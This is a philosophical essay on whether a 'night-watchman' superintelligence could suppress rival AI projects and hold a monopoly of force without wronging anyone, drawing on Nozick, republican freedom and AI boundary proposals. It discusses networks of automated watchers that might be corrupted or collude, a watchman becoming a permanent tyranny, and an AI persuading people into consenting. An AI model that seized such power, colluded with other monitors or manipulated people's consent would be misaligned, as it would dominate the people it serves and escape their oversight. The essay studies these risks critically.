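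A system built purely for defence is the hardest case for the watchman. Suppose a small country that never signed the treaty builds an AI system that can shoot down anything that enters its airspace, including whatever the watchman sends. Nozick mentions self-defence as a respectable reason for gaining power. The watchman could object that it could no longer stop someone inside the country from making a virus. But the country hasn't decided to shelter such a person, and Nozick has already said that others may have to accept a weaker position.

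The answer changes if the shield can also strike back automatically. Even if its builders call it defensive, a system that destroys foreign launch sites whenever it detects an attack could start a war because of a faulty sensor, without any human deciding to. On this reasoning, the watchman could insist that a human approve any strike abroad, but it couldn't forbid the shield. Neither proposal seems to leave room for such a shield, because both need a watchman that nobody can keep out.

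### When catastrophe is possible

In extreme cases, Nozick's principle gives results that few people would accept. Warren imagines a Professor Evil, who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. If he is planning to press it, we may stop him. But if he is only an eccentric who enjoys owning the machine, Nozick's principle would let him keep it, because he would still have to make a further wrong decision before anyone came to harm. Warren reports that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to make an exception for such cases.

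Nozick raises this exception in a footnote to his third chapter, where he asks whether side-constraints are absolute or whether we may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He says he hopes largely to avoid the question, and he can, because his agency deals with criminals such as horse thieves. A defender of the watchman has to answer it, because the reason for suppressing rivals is that one of them might kill everybody.

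Warren's version of the exception, which he states without fully endorsing it, applies when a catastrophe is *imminent*. Professor Evil's finished machine might qualify. A laboratory that may build something dangerous in five years probably doesn't, so a watchman would need a looser exception to close it now. But if we drop "imminent" and also accept low probabilities, the exception could cover much ordinary science.

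It also matters whether we judge projects separately or together. Each of the twenty laboratories in the earlier example can truthfully say that its own 1 percent risk is hardly a looming catastrophe, but their combined risk of 18 percent is much closer to one. If the exception applies to the combined risk, it might justify stopping enough laboratories to reduce that risk, but not obviously all of them, or for ever. The treaty proposal partly respects this limit, because the watchman would let others build stronger systems as it improved itself. However, those systems would always have to remain weaker than the watchman, and a permanent restriction is hard to justify as a response to an emergency.

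Even when the exception applies, it may not remove the wrong. McMahan would say that the need to protect innocent people overrides the five-year-old's right to liberty, but that the child still has the right. A harmless builder whom the watchman stopped could likewise say that it had wronged him, even if it had no better choice. Admitting the wrong but arguing that it was necessary may be the most honest defence of suppressing rivals, but it gives up Nozick's aim of showing that a protector could gain its monopoly without wronging anyone.

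People who fear the watchman could also appeal to the exception. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* regards global authoritarianism as an existential risk in itself. If permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe, and the watchman has a serious chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the exception might permit others to stop its builders by force. Each side could then sincerely claim to be preventing the worst outcome. The stronger side would act on its own estimate of the risk, as Nozick's dominant agency does when it decides whose methods are reliable.

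### Several protectors in balance

Peterson and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a single trustworthy protector. They cite Karl Popper's view that political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and began asking whether there had to be one ruler. In their view, anyone who could give the first superintelligence the right goal could also prevent it from taking over. They would use that ability to spread the technology among many parties with different aims, who would check each other as institutions do now.

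This idea is attractive, but keeping a balance of power would be harder than choosing the first system's goal. The builders of the first system could decide its goal themselves. A balance of power would require everyone who built a later system to show similar restraint, or the others to be able to stop those who didn't. If Nielsen is right that the power itself is the main danger, spreading it widely has the further problem that more people would hold it.

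Peterson and colleagues proposed a mechanism for stopping unrestrained actors, which they developed for weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. Many automated watchers would monitor the world and each other, and would act at once against any watcher that malfunctioned. The design would be public, and all the parties would switch the system on at the same time, so that nobody would have to trust a single institution. Suppose there are five watchers, any three of which can act, and each has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least three are corrupt is below 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single watcher. But the advantage shrinks quickly if the watchers share a design, or if they learn to collude, as Cowen expected protection agencies to do.

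Reaching such a balance may be more dangerous than living in it. Engineers could probably work out the designs before anyone could build them, which would give governments time to agree on a joint launch. But each government would also learn from the designs that a rival might soon be able to strike. Even if nobody wanted a war, each would have a reason to move first out of fear that another would. Peterson and colleagues call this a *Hobbesian trap* and admit that they see no simple answer. It resembles Nozick's game, in which Ann does at least as well by obstructing Bob as by not obstructing him, whatever he does.

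The treaty researcher's version, with an American and a Chinese watchman, could reach deadlock. The American watchman might try to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese one tried to stop it from intervening, and the researcher leaves open how they would settle this. Another commenter imagines a "Guardian Council" of AI systems and human overseers that the major powers would run together. Each power would be tempted to break away and build its own superior system, so the council would have to watch its founders as closely as everyone else. The commenter doubts that the council would be stable for long, but thinks it could be a step towards something better.

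Balance among the protectors also does little to help someone who wants to stay out of the arrangement. Peterson and colleagues acknowledge that their network would have an effective monopoly of force. Nozick counted agencies that agree on a common judge as one dominant agency, and a country that wanted to build its own shield would have to face all the watchers together.

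## Can a protector with overwhelming power leave people alone?

A night-watchman superintelligence would affect almost everyone, whatever it did. Governments might cut their armies because of it, and people might move to places they had once thought too dangerous. Even doing nothing would affect the people who were relying on it to act. If interfering with people meant affecting them, such a protector could leave almost no one alone.

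Nozick can answer that interfering with someone means crossing a boundary set by their rights, and that most effects cross none. If Ann opens a bakery and takes half of Bob's customers, she changes his life far more than a stranger who shoves him in the street. But only the stranger crosses Bob's boundary, because Bob has no right to his customers' money. An agent with enormous influence can therefore leave people alone, as long as it doesn't cross their boundaries.

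### Influence without interference

The watchman might need this distinction just to fund itself. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that it could earn the resources to improve itself by taking part ethically in the world economy. Suppose it buys so much copper that the price doubles. Builders cancel projects on every continent, and some electricians lose their jobs. The watchman has still interfered with nobody if the sellers owned the copper and sold it willingly.

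The same answer helps with a puzzle about distant effects. Driving to the shops delays other drivers by a few seconds, which may change whom they meet, which children they have and eventually who kills whom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, we should apparently be as passive as possible. Unforeseen benefits don't cancel the harms on their view, because they see no special moral significance in doing good to match that of doing harm (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act increases someone's risk of harm, judged beforehand.

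Drivers can use this reply because they don't know whom they will harm, but a superintelligence sometimes might. If it can predict that higher copper prices will lead a particular electrician to rob and kill his neighbour, then buying copper increases the neighbour's risk. On Nozick's view, the superintelligence still doesn't interfere with her, because only the electrician crosses her boundary. Nozick's answer doesn't depend on ignorance, so it suits a well-informed protector better than Unruh's does. It is also very permissive. A protector could outbid a critic for every flat the critic tried to rent, and Nozick would have little ground for calling this interference.

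### Who draws the boundaries?

All of this assumes that the protector doesn't decide where the boundaries lie. For Nozick, natural rights set them before the agency starts operating, though he notes that other philosophers would set them differently.

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005), the law professors Sunstein and Vermeule describe a homeowner who sues a factory over air pollution. They argue that a court that rules against her has acted, by giving the factory a right to pollute. Nozick could reply that the court either recognises a right the factory already had or wrongs the homeowner by ignoring hers. But he couldn't say this if the protector decided who had which rights. Such a protector could rule that her house wasn't hers and then take it without crossing any boundary.

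A watchman could do this just by deciding what counts as an invasion, much as Nozick's agency decides whose procedures are reliable. It wouldn't have to rewrite property law.

Consent raises a similar problem, because an act that would otherwise cross a person's boundary is allowed if he consents, and a very persuasive protector could get people to consent. Nozick thinks a person may permit others to do anything to him, unless he has an obligation to a third party not to. He rejects Locke's view that nobody can give another person permission to kill him. Suppose the watchman uses only true statements to persuade a whole town to let it read everyone's letters. It has crossed no boundary, even if the townspeople would have refused had they known why it wanted to read them.

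Nozick thinks that someone uses people as means if he hides a purpose that would make them refuse to cooperate. But he leaves most such cases to moral philosophy because, in his view, political philosophy is mainly about physical aggression. Leaving them out is reasonable when people are about equally persuasive. A protector that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would need a stricter rule, such as never asking for powers beyond its mandate.

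### Two assaults

Suppose an independent beats up Tom, a client of Nozick's agency, and then Sam, who isn't a client, while one of the agency's guards watches and does nothing. If the guard had held Sam's arms, the agency would have violated Sam's rights. Instead, it only declines to help him, which for Nozick violates no right. The agency breaks its contract with Tom and owes him for that, but it still hasn't assaulted him.

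Many philosophers think doing harm is morally different from allowing it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several explanations. Philippa Foot distinguishes starting a harmful sequence of events, or keeping it going, from removing an obstacle to it or failing to stop it. The attacker starts such a sequence and the guard fails to stop it. Warren Quinn argues that your body is yours only if your say over it can outweigh other people's greater needs, so others may not injure you just because they would gain more than you lose. Fiona Woollard adds that your body wouldn't be yours either if you always had to use it to help people who needed rescuing, so people must sometimes be permitted to allow harm.

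These arguments apply to a guard who is tired, frightened or outnumbered. But a superintelligence that could stop every assault with almost no effort chooses to allow each one it doesn't stop. Jonathan Bennett thinks killing tends to seem worse than letting die because killing is usually easier to avoid. For this protector, stopping an assault would be about as easy as not committing one, so on Bennett's view the moral difference between allowing an assault and committing one would disappear.

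Frances Kamm points out that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, but that reasons based on an agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. On Woollard's view, the watchman might then still have to respect Sam's claim not to be beaten up, but if it has no life of its own to lead, it couldn't use Woollard's reason for not helping him. Neither philosopher draws this conclusion about a protector, and it wouldn't hold if the watchman had a life that mattered to it.

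A protector without that excuse needs reasons for staying out that come from the people it protects. Sam might have agreed to the fight, as boxers do. Or the assault might happen in his kitchen, where the watchman could have stopped it only by watching everybody's kitchens. Hosein argues in *Doing, Allowing, and the State* that a state doesn't authorise an act merely by failing to prevent it, especially if it holds back out of respect for people's rights. That argument applies to the assault in the kitchen, but not to one that the watchman sees in the street and ignores.

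### Once everyone is a client

Suppose Sam and everybody else also buy policies. The agency can no longer say that it merely declined to help a stranger. If it fails to stop an assault, either it has broken a contract or the policy didn't cover that assault. A human agency can promise only reasonable efforts and say that it had no guard nearby, but a protector that can stop any assault doesn't have that excuse, so its policy would have to state which assaults it would permit.

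The treaty watchman's mandate does something like this, because it leaves one-off murders to national governments. Governments may have good reasons for wanting this, such as running their own police, but a murdered woman's family could ask who agreed to it on her behalf. Nozick also holds that a state that claims its citizens' allegiance must be scrupulously neutral between them, so it couldn't protect some from murder and ignore similar murders of others.

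Sunstein and Vermeule go further, arguing that a government can never simply not act, because it always has to choose some policy. If each execution would prevent about eighteen murders, as they suppose, a government without the death penalty would be choosing those deaths, and they think it might be obliged to execute murderers instead. Carol Steiker objects in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005) that a government kills on purpose when it executes someone, but not when it deters too few murders. By the same reasoning, a watchman that foresaw every murder it left to the police wouldn't intend any of them.

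Lee, in *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* (2011), thinks Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. One study estimated that 12,545 people died between 1995 and 2005 because Congress had repealed the national speed limits. Lee says that Sunstein and Vermeule's reasoning implies that the federal government killed those people.

Hosein thinks the mistake is to treat acting and doing harm as the same thing. In his main example, a driver can save five drowning people only by running over a man who has fallen in the road. If she stops, the five die, but she hasn't killed them. Hosein thinks a police officer on duty would also have to stop. So the difference between doing and allowing harm can still limit how a protector helps people, even when it no longer excuses the protector for not helping.

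Tom's contract can't remove that limit. Hosein uses the analogy of a man who promises to trade somebody else's iPod for theatre tickets. The other party gets no right to the iPod, because the man had none to transfer. Likewise, a bodyguard can promise to step in front of a punch, but she can't give her employer a right to have her injure a stranger. So an agency that owes Tom protection still may not break Ruth's leg to provide it.

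Lee is less sure. He imagines Sophie, a prisoner whose guard will free five children if she shoots another prisoner, Bruno. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers, but Lee no longer finds this clear if they are her own and Bruno has already murdered one of their siblings. He thinks the difference between doing and allowing harm matters most among strangers, and matters less when the agent is supposed to protect the victims.

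Hosein holds that a duty to protect someone is also a reason not to harm him. A bodyguard fails at her job if she lets somebody punch her employer, and also if she punches him herself. Once everyone is a client, so is Bruno, and the protector would have extra reasons both for and against killing him. Lee denies that a duty to protect Bruno adds anything to the ordinary reason not to kill him. If I owe you money and steal from you, he says, I break the rule against theft, but I haven't yet failed to pay my debt. Hosein's view seems closer to what people expect of a protector, since nobody would hire a bodyguard whose contract let her punch them.

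Lee argues that because a government forbids everyone else to punish, it must show that it has found the right person and that the punishment fits the offense. This requirement would be at least as strong for a watchman that nobody could resist. Lee doesn't conclude that a government may kill or imprison people whenever that would save lives.

### Tying people's hands

A protector that has weakened people can't claim to be a mere bystander when someone attacks them. Hosein considers a man who breaks your legs with a baseball bat. You could have parried his blows with a cricket bat, but someone else had tied your hands. The person who tied them didn't break your legs, but we might well say he was complicit.

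McMahan draws a related distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. If a firefighter sets up a net for a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy pulls it away, McMahan thinks the enemy kills him. But if your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to a starving village by mistake, and you phone to stop him, you merely let the villagers die, because you were providing the help and it hadn't yet reached them.

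On this account, a watchman that decides not to send guards after all merely allows whatever happens next. But if it destroys a country's missiles and then stands aside during an invasion, it does harm, because it has removed a defence that it didn't provide.

Hosein thinks ordinary states escape this charge because their bans on private force are fair and make each person safer, so people have no complaint if the bans also expose them to some risk. That is plausible where the police answer most calls. But it would be very hard to tell Taiwan that it had no complaint if a treaty stopped it from building its own defences and still allowed China to invade. A watchman therefore has less freedom to stay out of other people's quarrels the more thoroughly it suppresses other protectors.

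### Power that nobody uses

People may also object to living under a power that could do almost anything to them, even if it never does. The Romans regarded a slave as unfree however kind his master was. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) describes the modern republican version of this idea. On this view, any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom, because even a slave whose master lets him do as he likes needs the master's permission.

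Someone can also interfere without dominating. In one of Pettit's examples, you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell him to return it only with a day's notice. If you ask for it tonight and he refuses, he interferes with you, but on terms that you set and can change.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, explains that they disagree with republicans about the meaning of freedom, not about republican policies. They look at which combinations of actions other people would prevent. Suppose a servant wants to criticise his master and also keep his job. If there is a 30 percent chance that the master would dismiss him, he is to that extent unfree to do both. If the chance is practically zero, the master's power hardly reduces his freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant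 who is strong and clever enough to rule his community but prefers to live alone in a cave in the hills. In Kramer's view, the giant's neighbours are no less free just because he could rule them.

Pettit objects that if a low probability of interference made people free, they could free themselves by flattering the powerful. Carter and Kramer can reply that flatterers are still less free, because they have lost every combination of actions that leaves out the flattery. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty* argues that neither side can explain the liberty that people lose under domination. According to Pettit, Niko Kolodny thinks we should object to inferiority, and would replace the ideal of non-domination with one of non-subordination.

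If an unused capacity to interfere is enough for domination, as republicans hold, then any three strong strangers on a quiet street also seem to dominate you. Republicans can answer that the law would punish the strangers for interfering, but nobody could punish the watchman.

None of these philosophers wrote about a superintelligent protector, but one can apply their views to the watchman that sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and merely warns Russia that the invasion will fail. On Carter and Kramer's view, the warning takes nothing from Russia, which already had no chance of conquering Poland once the watchman was ready to stop it. Poland becomes freer, because an invasion is now very unlikely. One has to weigh this gain against the probability that the watchman will misuse its power. Carter treats the relation between power and freedom as empirical, so somebody would have to estimate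 that probability.

Suppose each of 200 countries has a 5 percent chance of losing its independence to an invader this century, so that on average ten will lose it. If a watchman prevents all of these invasions but has a 1 percent chance of subjugating everyone, the expected number falls to two. By this measure, the watchman looks worth having as long as its chance of subjugating everyone is below 5 percent. But the calculation counts an occupation that may end in ten years the same as one that nobody could ever end, and there are no earlier watchmen from which to estimate the 1 percent.

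Pettit could accept all these numbers and still object. A watchman that can stop Russia's army could also stop an election in Poland. On his view, the warning to Russia is acceptable only if the countries subject to the watchman control when it may use its strength, as you control the key to your cupboard. The treaty gives that control only to the major powers acting together, so Poland would have no say and even China couldn't exercise that control alone.

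Perhaps engineers could prove that the watchman would never exceed its mandate. Unlike a master who happens to be kind, it then couldn't decide to be cruel. But someone wrote the mandate and someone may be able to change it, and Pettit could argue that those people dominate everyone who has no say in it. The proof would do more to satisfy Carter and Kramer, though they would still have to ask how likely a bad amendment was.

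### Boundaries for AI systems

Some AI researchers have tried to define boundaries precisely enough for a machine to respect them. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, describes a living system's boundary as something that roughly separates its inside from its outside, such as a cell's membrane, a person's skin or the fence around a family's yard. He argues that this concept is missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory. The index to his *«Boundaries» Sequence* connects that gap to problems in AI alignment and existential risk.

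Later in the sequence, Critch divides the world around one living system into four parts: the system's insides, an active boundary through which it acts, a passive boundary through which it takes things in, and the environment. The boundary holds to the extent that the environment affects the insides only through the passive part, and the insides affect the environment only through the active part. A letter respects your boundary because it reaches you through your eyes, which are part of the passive boundary, while a knife breaches it by cutting through your skin.

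This definition has one clear advantage over Nozick's boundaries, since a protector couldn't move a person's skin by making a ruling. But it covers much less. Ruth's horse isn't inside her skin, so someone could steal it without breaking through any physical boundary of hers. Viruses and tumours have boundaries too, and somebody has to decide that they don't count. The definition also does little about persuasion, because a message that led someone to give up everything he owned would reach him through his eyes and ears like any other.

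David Dalrymple, who proposed the "night watchman Singleton", wants boundaries for a more practical purpose. He hopes that engineers can build a formal model of the world, list prohibitions in it, and check before an AI system acts that it is very unlikely to break them. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that people can find a list of prohibitions that they understand, that an AI system could feasibly follow, and that would make an existential catastrophe unlikely. Rules against violating boundaries are his leading candidates for the list. Even if the hypothesis is true, such a list could prevent extinction and still leave out much of what people have a right to.

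The philosopher William D'Alessandro pointed out that this work has a lot in common with libertarian ethics. He encouraged its readers to look at what philosophers have written since Nozick before trying to reinvent it, and Dalrymple acknowledged taking the phrase "night watchman" from Nozick. D'Alessandro also recommended the literature on republicanism, which reveals a gap in both definitions. Critch's definition measures what crosses a boundary, and Dalrymple's prohibitions concern what an AI system may do, so a watchman that never touched anyone would pass both tests even if a single person could order it to start.
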